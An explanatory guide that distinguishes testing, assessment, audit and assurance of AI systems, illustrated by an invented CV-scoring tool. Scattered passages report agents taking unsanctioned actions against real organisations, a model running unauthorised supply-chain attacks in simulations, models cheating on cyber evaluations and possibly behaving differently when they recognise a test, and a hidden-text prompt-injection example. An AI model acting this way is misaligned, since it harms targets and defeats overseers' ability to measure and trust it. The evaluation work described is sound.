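# How testing, assessment, audit and assurance of AI systems differ

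## What the four words mean and why they are confused

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence need to know how it behaves and how far anyone should rely on it. The work of finding out has four main names. Testing means running an AI system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does. An assessment is a judgement about risks, effects or whether precautions are adequate. An auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports the findings. Assurance means giving people who must rely on a claim good grounds for believing it. In practice the four overlap. Auditors run tests, assessors read old audit reports, and a firm that sells "AI assurance" may do any of this work.

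The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It also acknowledges that technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear what standards AI systems, or the people assuring them, should meet.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each one. An employer with 50,000 applicants a year buys it, and its recruiters read only the CVs that score above a cut-off. A fault that affects one applicant in a hundred would affect 500 people a year, and few of them would learn why they heard nothing back.

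### The parts of any examination

An examination of the CV tool has the same few parts whatever people call it: an object, usually some criteria to judge it against, evidence, an examiner, a time when the examination takes place, and someone who reads the result and relies on it.

Accountants worked out most of this list long ago. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (MIA, 2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the profession's framework, gives five elements: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. The three parties are the practitioner who does the examination, the party responsible for the information, and the report's intended users. The five elements do not include the time of the examination, perhaps because a set of accounts covers a fixed period and does not change afterwards, whereas AI systems do.

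**The object** may be a model, a system or an organisation. The model is the trained network, which in the CV tool turns text into a score. The system is the model plus the software, settings, safeguards and people around it, including the upload form, the cut-off and the recruiter. A good model can be part of a bad system. If the upload form garbles CVs laid out in two columns, the model will give qualified people low scores, and testing the model alone won't reveal the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

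**Criteria** are the standards, rules, thresholds or claims against which someone examines the object. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool must be fair" is not a suitable criterion because two competent examiners could apply it and reach opposite conclusions. An examiner can apply "men and women must clear the cut-off at rates no more than five percentage points apart", even if it turns out to be the wrong rule.

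**Evidence** depends on how much access the examiner has. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as the reasoning steps the model writes before answering. White-box access covers the full internals, which for Brundage and colleagues include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and its training data. All three terms describe access to the model, so even white-box access does not provide the meeting minutes and interviews an examiner needs to learn why the employer chose its cut-off.

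**The examiner** may be a first party (the organisation itself), a second party (a customer or someone else the organisation has a contract with) or a third party (a body independent of both). For the CV tool, the software company is the first party and the employer is the second.

Writers define first, second and third parties differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, classifies parties by their interest in the object being assessed, so a consultant who acts for the software company and under its control still does first-party work. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses the term "contracted second party", which seems to describe the same consultant. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats work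 as third-party if it is done by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The same consultant could therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on which definition the contract uses. Writers also disagree about whether an audit needs a third party at all.

**The moment** is a point in the system's lifecycle: planning, data and training, internal use, release, operation, modification or retirement. Internal use means that a developer uses a model in its own work, which may begin before release or happen without one. The software company might use the tool to screen its own job applicants for a year before selling it. The date on a result matters because changes to the model, the software or users' behaviour can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

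**The reader** is whoever relies on the result. The software company's engineers want to know what to fix, and the employer wants to know whether to sign. The reader may also belong to the organisation being examined. For example, ICAEW allows for an engagement in which management is responsible for the operations and the board reads the report.

### Where the words came from

Each word had a settled meaning in another field before it was applied to AI. Software engineers have long used "test" to mean running code on a known input and checking that the output is right. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in businesses, still reserves "test" for a repeatable check that passes or fails, and uses "evaluation" for a score over many cases. Many AI developers use "evaluation" for all of this work.

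Impact assessment comes from public policy and social science. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a post by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), describes it as a way to anticipate a policy's effects on people's health, their economic status or the environment. Audit began as a check on financial statements, mainly for material fraud or error, and later spread to tax and data protection.

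Assurance, in the sense used here, is also an accounting term, and it is broader than audit. MIA explains that, for historical financial information, an audit gives the higher level of confidence ("reasonable assurance") and a review gives the lower level ("limited assurance").

Another vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. According to ISO/IEC, its core terms began as a way to discuss the certification of traditional manufactured goods. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe as an example. A standard might set the pressure that a pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. The laboratory's test report is only evidence. Somebody must then decide whether it shows that the pipe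 meets the standard, and somebody must issue a statement that it does. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer issues it and a certification if an independent body does.

These vocabularies caused little conflict when the people who used them seldom met. Pipe engineers, for example, rarely needed to agree with tax auditors on the meaning of "audit". People now apply all of these vocabularies to AI, because a single AI product can be software, a matter of public policy, the subject of a commercial claim and a regulated good at the same time, as the CV tool is.

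Some terms had also changed meaning before the AI field borrowed them. CDEI points out that the term "bias audit" comes from discrimination research, in which sociologists sent out two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. The term does not come from accountancy. The method is a test, and it suits the CV tool exactly.

### What goes wrong when people mix them up

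*AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study for the British government, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. Only half said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. Asked which term they preferred for the whole activity, 10% chose "AI assurance", the government's own term, and 30% chose "AI governance". Those who did see a difference between the words described it in different ways. One respondent called an audit "a form of test which is carried out by a third party", while another said that testing happens before release and audit and assessment happen afterwards.

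Specialists also use these words inconsistently, even within the US Department of Commerce. Carnahan and Phelps, writing for one of its agencies, treat an audit as one way to gather evidence within a conformity assessment. NTIA, another of its agencies, calls an audit broader than a conformity assessment.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the civil-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and that the ambiguity feeds "misaligned expectations". For example, red-teaming means testing by people or programs that actively look for failures, but organisations use it for different purposes. Some use it to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which takes a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try. Others use it to check whether a particular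 safeguard holds, which may call for a few specialists and a fixed protocol. A buyer who asks only for "red-teaming" could get either.

In a contract, confusion about these words tends to surface when somebody else needs to rely on the work. Suppose the employer's contract requires an annual "audit" of the CV tool. The software company has two of its own staff complete a checklist and sends the employer the result. The employer expected findings from a qualified outsider that it could show a regulator. Each side can say that it read "audit" in a normal way.

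IANS's *Audits, Assessments and Testing* (2022), guidance from a cybersecurity advisory firm, describes the same confusion in security work, where people often say "audit" when they mean an advisory assessment, and where outsiders may refuse to accept results from someone without the right accreditation. For example, a company may check itself against the payment card industry's security standard, but this self-check is useful only for deciding whether the company is ready for the formal audit. The person who performs the formal audit is called an "assessor", which probably adds to the confusion.

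Laws have the same problem on a larger scale. Bogen compares several that ask for quite different work:

- The EU's AI Act requires "conformity assessments" of high-risk systems, which look mainly at whether the provider has procedures such as risk management in place.
- The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, each ending in a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
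- Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination relied on impact assessments, in which organisations using a system describe its purpose, its risks and how they measure and reduce bias.
- California's SB 1047, which never became law, would have sent third-party auditors to check developers' compliance with the statute itself.

A lawmaker who borrows one of these words without the arrangements that go with it may achieve very little. Bogen doubts that audits under the Digital Services Act will lead to suitable action when nobody has set out concretely how platforms should handle specific risks. In other words, the law provides for an examiner, a date and a report, but its criteria lack detail.

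New York City's Local Law 144, which covers tools much like the CV scorer, has the opposite difficulty. It requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a specific measure of bias. Bogen (2025), in the May talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, called this excellent for comparing organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. An employer could comply with the law while the tool marked down applicants in a way the measure misses. She sees a wider danger in a law that appears to achieve its goal but doesn't, and in "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

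People also make the opposite mistake. CDEI observed that they sometimes use impact assessments, which are open-ended, to establish compliance with common requirements, and end up with complex and burdensome paperwork when a standard check could have worked.

### Working definitions

No one has the authority to settle what these words mean. NTIA calls the work of defining terms in AI policy "ongoing and fluid", and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026) still calls for a standard lexicon. The definitions in the table are one choice among several. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for all such work, while Kim and colleagues largely confine "audit" to a system's outcomes after deployment and use "assurance" more broadly.

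| Activity | Working definition | A question about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running a model or system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does | Does a CV's score change when only the applicant's name changes? |
| Assessment | A judgement about risk, impact or adequacy that draws on tests and other evidence | Whom could the tool harm, how badly, and are the employer's precautions enough? |
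| Audit | A systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in reported findings | Does the evidence show that the tool and the employer's use of it meet the law and the contract? |
| Assurance | Justified confidence in a claim, given to people who must rely on it, and the work that produces that confidence | Why should a rejected applicant believe the employer's claim that the tool treats everyone alike? |

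The activities differ most in what they require. Testing requires something that runs, so nobody can test the CV tool while it is still a plan, though somebody can assess the plan. A test doesn't need a pass mark, because an engineer may only want to know how far scores move when the name changes. An assessment can begin before anyone has agreed on criteria, and often has to, since part of the job is to work out which harms matter. An audit needs criteria because the auditor reports against them. Assurance needs a reader, and ICAEW recognises an assurance engagement only where the report has at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the information.

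The four questions can also have conflicting answers. The CV tool might give a CV the same score under fifty different names, but an assessor might still advise against using the tool because it marks down career breaks. An auditor might find that the software company had met every term of its contract, even though the contract's limits were far too loose. The rejected applicant sees neither the test results nor the contract.

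## Testing: measuring what a system does

Suppose the employer asks a tester to find out whether the CV tool treats applicants differently because of their names. Before reporting a number, the tester has to make several choices that affect what it means. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers most of these choices in order. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who run automatically scored tests, but the same steps apply to most other tests.

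### From a question to a score

The tester first chooses a property and defines it precisely enough to measure, for example "a CV falls on the same side of the cut-off whatever name is at the top". This definition leaves out age, career breaks and page layout. The tester should record these omissions at the start, so that nobody later cites the result as proof that the tool is fair in general.

Next the tester turns the property into tasks. For the CV tool, the tester could draw 300 CVs at random from last year's applications and make two copies of each, identical except for the name. Each pair is one trial, which the tool fails if only one copy clears the cut-off.

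Many testers save themselves this work by using a benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The International Network advises them to read some of the questions themselves first, and to check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard. Once every strong model scores near the top, the scores no longer distinguish between them.

The tester then sets up the system with the employer's cut-off and software version. The test should cover the upload form as well as the model, so the tester should upload files as applicants do. Less visible settings also affect results. Two hosting companies can run the same model with noticeably different results, and a model can answer identical requests differently even with its randomness setting at zero, so the guide recommends running each task several times.

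AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own, also need to be contained during testing, because a badly isolated agent can do harm. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organisations.

Testers also choose whether to measure a system's best behaviour or its typical behaviour. The employer cares about typical behaviour, so the tester should leave the CV tool's settings as the recruiters have them. A government that wants to know whether a model could break into a network cares about the best the model can do, because a determined attacker would try many approaches. Drawing out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation, can include rewording the instructions, allowing more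 time for reasoning or supplying better tools.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. A tester who keeps rewording a prompt until the model does well on certain questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside two to five tasks for experimenting freely, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

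Scoring is easy for the CV tool because software can compare each score with the cut-off. Essays, plans and advice are harder to score, so testers often have another language model grade them against written criteria. Testers should compare a sample of the model's grades with human grades.

A test score also depends on how the tester combines repeated attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has an average score of 30%, but it scores 97% if the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works. The average is more useful to someone who will use the model once, while the higher figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do with ten tries and no penalty for failing.

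Finally, the tester compares the score with a threshold, if there is one. The employer and the tester might agree that the tool passes only if it fails none of the 300 trials. They should agree on this before the test, because people who have already seen four failures will be tempted to accept four. The International Network recommends preregistration, which means writing down, reviewing and approving the planned experiments before anyone connects the model. Even if the tool meets the threshold, the employer still needs an assessment to decide whether to use it.

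### Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift and tendencies

Benchmarks are mainly useful for comparison. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on a set of hacking challenges called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), a large improvement on the same tasks. The challenges were not a random sample of real companies' networks, so the 38% is not an estimate of the share of real companies Astra could break into.

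Red-teamers look for failures. For example, one might hide white text in a CV that instructs the CV tool's model to give it full marks. Red-teaming produces a list of failures rather than a failure rate, because red-teamers choose the inputs they think are most likely to cause failures.

Developers can score each new model by replaying the list of known attacks on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to give forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a fixed set of tests can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

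Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something. The International Network describes them as comparing people who have the AI system with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. For the CV tool, the employer could give the scores to a random half of its recruiters, then ask experienced managers to rate both groups' shortlists without knowing which group made each one. AISI used a pilot study of this general kind to explore how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks because they need human participants, but they reveal problems that benchmarks miss, such as recruiters ignoring the scores or trusting them too much.

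Other tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, rather than what it is capable of doing. The results depend heavily on the situations the tester chooses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's tests included a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In September 2026, however, AISI found that in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software the target depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

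Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better than its predecessor across ordinary coding work and worse in one unusual kind of situation. Someone who read only one of the results would get the wrong idea of the model.

### What a result supports

A single failed test proves that a system can fail in that way. If the CV tool accepts a CV under one name and rejects it under another, and the tester has confirmed that nothing else differed, later successes cannot undo the finding.

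Finding no failures proves less, because the tester may have been lucky. Suppose the tool fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

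With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. For an employer with 50,000 applicants a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 people whose result depends on their name. The true number may well be zero, but if it were 500, a tester who ran 300 trials would still see no failures about one time in twenty.

The tester would need 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 50 applicants, and 30,000 to bring it down to five. If the tool fails one of the original 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 applicants.

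This arithmetic holds only if the scoring catches every failure. The tester must also fix the number of trials beforehand and report all of them, since anyone can get a clean run by discarding failed trials. Finally, the tool must stay the same after the test, but AI products often change.

The trials must be independent too. A tester who runs 30 pairs of CVs ten times each has 300 results, but for only 30 applicants. If the tool treats a given CV the same way every time, the bound is close to 10%, not 1%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report on such problems, including the habit of treating accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions as accuracy on all questions of that kind.

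Above all, the trials must resemble real use. If the tester picks 300 tidy CVs with a single column of text, the result applies only to similar CVs. The employer may learn very little about a small group even from a random sample. Say that 2% of applicants, or 1,000 people a year, use a two-column layout. A random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and if the system handles all six correctly, the tester still can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 40% within that group. (This figure comes from the full equation because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for numbers this small.) If the employer is worried about two-column CVs, the tester should deliberately include more of them and report their results separately.

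The bound also gives no protection against people who are looking for failures, because it assumes that new applications resemble a random sample of last year's. That assumption fails for an applicant who has read online that hidden white text works.

### How tests mislead

Running more trials lowers the bound, but it doesn't help if they are the wrong trials.

The most basic problem is measuring the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The name test for the CV tool has low construct validity if the employer treats it as a test of sex discrimination. The tool might ignore the applicant's name but mark down a CV that mentions a women's football team, which suggests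 the applicant is a woman.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating here includes searching online for a benchmark's answers or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Software that checks only the final answer will count the task as solved, so testers need to read records of what the model did.

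Benchmark scores may be poor predictors even when nobody cheats. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, points to a gap between agents' scores and their real-world results. AISI accepts a similar limit in its own work, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI, while others that people find hard are easy for it.

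A model may also have seen the test questions in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a version that OpenAI rebuilt using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. Training on the older vulnerabilities, or on write-ups of them, could explain the gap. The newer ones could also be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

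Testers can reduce the problem by keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme NIST launched in 2026 that tests models on data they can't have seen beforehand. The CV tester should ask whether the software company trained the tool on the employer's past applications. If it did, the tool may handle last year's CVs better than next year's.

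Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and a large test that AISI published in December 2026 shows how easily this can happen. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, with a twelfth cut off by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

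GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours for its successful runs and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra's. If AISI had stopped every run at five hours, it would have recorded no successes for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. It had reported in an earlier study that raising the limit on computing power changes both agents' measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

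The same test shows how far a setup can be from the conditions in which people use a model. Zorz lists the main differences:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the versions open to the public.
- The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.
- By mistake, AISI set up a router in a way that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
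- The machines lacked recent security updates, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. The small size could have made it harder, by giving the models fewer ways in, or easier, by giving them less to search through. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable for testing what the models can do, because an attacker might get round the safeguards, but it would be the wrong choice for testing what the public can do with the models.

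AISI's result therefore shows that, from that starting point, both models can take over a hardened network without human help, using routes that nobody planted. The arithmetic for clean trials also works for successes, so 12 successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78%. That bound applies only to further runs on Zero Energy, and one network is too small a sample to estimate the success rate across company networks.

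AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' performance. That is fair for the simulated network, but the results don't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against a company with a security team watching. The UK government (2025) made the same general point about the institute's earlier results, describing them as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

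A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Evaluators look for signs of this in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and the International Network asks them to report any they find. But a model can respond to cues that it is being tested without mentioning them, and researchers have no settled way to measure how often that happens.

Cues that a system is being tested are hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that works out that it is running at a testing institute has a strong clue that it is in a test. The experiment did not examine whether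 an agent behaves differently once it has that clue.

Test recognition undermines clean results the most. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 30,000 clean trials are no more reassuring than 300. This could matter even for something as simple as the CV tool if it runs on a general-purpose language model, because a batch of 300 pairs of nearly identical CVs would look nothing like a normal day's applications. The tester could reduce the risk by submitting the CVs over several weeks, mixed with real ones.

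### What a test report must disclose

Readers can check for these problems only if they know how the tester ran the test. "No failures found" could be the result of testing 300 random CVs or ten hand-picked ones. For the CV tool, the report should give the software version, the settings, the source of the CVs, the number of trials (including any the tester discarded), the threshold and the date the parties agreed on it. Where elicitation matters, the report should also give the approaches the tester tried and the limits on time and computing power.

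Many reports have left out this sort of information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. The paper uses "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, so its findings apply to test reports. It marked each report 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine points, depending on how fully the report covered that point. The average mark was 0.86. The averages for four Google DeepMind reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

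| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 | The tester varied only names, not age or career breaks |
| Assumptions | 12 | Next year's applicants will resemble last year's |
| Testers' expertise | 12 | The tester has studied hiring discrimination for ten years |
| Access and resources | 7 | The tester had two weeks and could see only the scores |
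| Selection of testers, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 | The software company chose and paid the tester |
| Conditions under which the result expires | 0 | The result lapses if the company changes the model or the employer moves the cut-off |

Almost every report mentioned limitations, but often only in general terms, without connecting them to particular choices of method. Outsiders probably most need the information at the bottom of the table. If a report doesn't state what access and resources the tester had, a reader can't tell whether the test found no problems because the system is safe or because the search was hurried. If it doesn't state when the result stops applying, a company can go on citing it after the product has changed.

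Staufer and colleagues graded the reports on what they disclosed, so a good test could get a low grade if it was poorly reported. Their sample also ends in early 2025. AISI was much more open about test conditions in its report on Zero Energy, which includes the institute's own router mistake. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. In the same month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

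Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a checklist of this background information that testers can publish separately or add to an existing report. They accept that small organisations may not have time to fill it in, and that readers will still struggle to verify its contents. Testers can black out confidential details, but there should be few in the CV tool's case. The employer could publish the number of trials, the source of the CVs and who paid for the test without revealing anything about how the model works.

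## Assessment: judging risk and impact

An assessment, in the narrower of the word's two senses, is the process of deciding whether to use a system, on what terms, and who will be responsible if something goes wrong. The employer would still have to make these decisions about the CV tool even if the tester had run 300 trials, found no failures and reported the tests in full.

### Two uses of the word

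In its broad sense, an assessment can be almost any examination. Brundage and colleagues define it as involving verification, evaluation or both. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. By this definition, an audit is one kind of assessment, and the 300-trial name test is also an assessment.

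The broad sense of "assessment" is convenient for writing about a whole field but too vague for a contract. An employer that asked for "an assessment" could receive a benchmark score.

In its narrow sense, an assessment is a judgement about risk or impact, and tests are only one input. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, used the word this way in a 2023 survey of methods, also titled *AI Assurance*. The survey describes using prompts, workshops, documents and discussions to anticipate how a system will affect people, usually before it is in use. It treats an audit as a possible part of an assessment, while Brundage and colleagues treat an audit as a type of assessment.

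### How an assessor would examine the CV tool

The Ada Lovelace Institute found no standard assessment process, but most methods shared five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the results. Someone assessing the CV tool would need to do some preparation first.

The assessor starts by describing how the employer will use the tool and whom it will affect. Recruiters never open a CV that scores below the cut-off, so if 10,000 of the 50,000 applicants clear it, the tool alone turns away the other 40,000. This is true even if the software company calls the tool a preparatory aid on the grounds that recruiters make the hiring decisions.

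Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can sometimes exempt a system from the high-risk rules because it performs only "a preparatory task". *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that preparatory tasks can still influence decisions. Some interviewees who discussed the same system disagreed on whether it was high-risk.

Next, the assessor lists possible harms, often in a workshop. The assessor might start from a list of human rights, or from scenarios in which somebody misuses the system or it fails, such as the upload form garbling two-column CVs. Systems can also do harm while working as designed. If the model marks applicants down for career breaks, it may be applying what it learned from past hiring decisions, which disadvantages people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness.

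The risks an assessment identifies depend on who takes part. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts a Canadian government procedure, in which the project team ranks the risks, with one from Britain's National Health Service, which uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. If the system is a hiring tool, someone who has returned to work after five years away would probably raise career breaks as a risk sooner than the tool's engineers would.

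The assessor then gathers evidence on each harm. Some comes from tests, but the assessor also needs complaint records, written procedures and interviews with recruiters, because some questions are not about the tool's behaviour. For example, tests cannot show whether rejected applicants can appeal. That depends on whether the employer tells them that software scored their CVs, who reads an appeal, and whether that person is allowed to overrule the score.

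The assessor uses the evidence to judge how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The assessor can often estimate the likelihood from test results. If the tool wrongly rejects 30 of 200 two-column CVs (15%) in testing, and 1,000 applicants a year use that layout, the employer should expect about 150 wrongful rejections a year.

Severity takes more judgement. Being rejected by one employer is a modest harm for most people. But if forty employers in the same city use the tool, it may reject the same person forty times for the same bad reason. An assessor who looks at only one employer would miss this.

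The assessor also needs something to compare the tool with. According to Bogen, the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required organisations to evaluate a new system against the decision process it replaced. Recruiters who skim 50,000 CVs also make mistakes, so a tool that wrongly rejects 150 people could still be an improvement.

The assessment then examines the safeguards. FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight, and it warned that people may defer too readily to a system's output. Even attentive overseers of the CV tool can't notice a wrongful rejection, because they see only the CVs it accepted. The employer could have recruiters read a random 500 of the rejected CVs each year, but with 150 wrongful rejections among 40,000, that sample would contain only about two of them. Recruiters would learn more by reading rejected two-column CVs.

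Finally, the assessor records what risk remains, and the employer names somebody to accept it. For the CV tool, part of the record might look like this:

| Possible harm | Evidence | Safeguard | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upload form garbles two-column CVs | The tool wrongly rejected 30 of 200 in a test | The software company repairs the form | A retest finds 2 errors in 200, or about 10 people a year | Head of recruitment |
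| The model marks down career breaks | Adding a two-year gap pushed 12 of 100 CVs below the cut-off | A recruiter reads every rejected CV that has a gap | The recruiters may share the model's preference | Head of human resources |
| Rejected applicants can't appeal | The employer has no appeals procedure | A recruiter rereads any CV on request | Most people won't ask | Nobody yet, so the launch waits |

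An assessment can also end with advice not to use the system. If the employer goes ahead, the record should include a date for the next review and list the changes that would prompt an earlier one, such as a new model or a higher cut-off.

The last column of the table shows that managers accept a risk that falls on applicants, who have usually had no say in the decision.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

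Impact and risk assessments differ mainly in which effects they consider. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an impact assessment considers good and bad effects, while a risk assessment looks at how likely harmful effects are. If the CV tool lets applicants hear back in two days instead of six weeks, that benefit belongs in an impact assessment.

In practice, an assessment's name is a poor guide to whether it judges risk or impact. The Government of Canada describes its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* as a "mandatory risk assessment tool". Federal departments must use it for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the tool has been compulsory since April 2019 and that its users include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The October 2025 version has 65 questions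 about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

Answers to the risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total, of which 55 depend on the data the system uses and 52 on its effects on people and the environment. Answers to the mitigation questions are worth up to 75. If a department earns at least 60 of the mitigation points (80%), it may take 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

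A project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III (high impact). If it also has 60 mitigation points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and it drops to Level II (moderate impact). With 59, it gets no reduction and stays in Level III.

The level determines what the department must do next, including the type of peer review and how far humans must be involved in decisions. However, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, which makes the score less reliable. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a project look safer when the department lacks information.

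Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the final version. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The questions cover matters that no test of the model could reveal, such as whom the department consulted, whether a decision is reversible and how people can challenge it.

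The EU's counterpart, the fundamental rights impact assessment, requires a written description instead of a score. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the provision from the AI Act. Before first using a high-risk system, certain organisations must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to those groups. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

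The EU counts software that analyses CVs as high-risk, but an ordinary private employer using it would not have to carry out this assessment. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations using AI for certain banking and insurance purposes. The software company must assess risks to fundamental rights as part of its risk management, but it doesn't set the employer's cut-off or handle appeals. The Act's preamble says the organisation using a system is "best placed" to understand how it will be used in practice.

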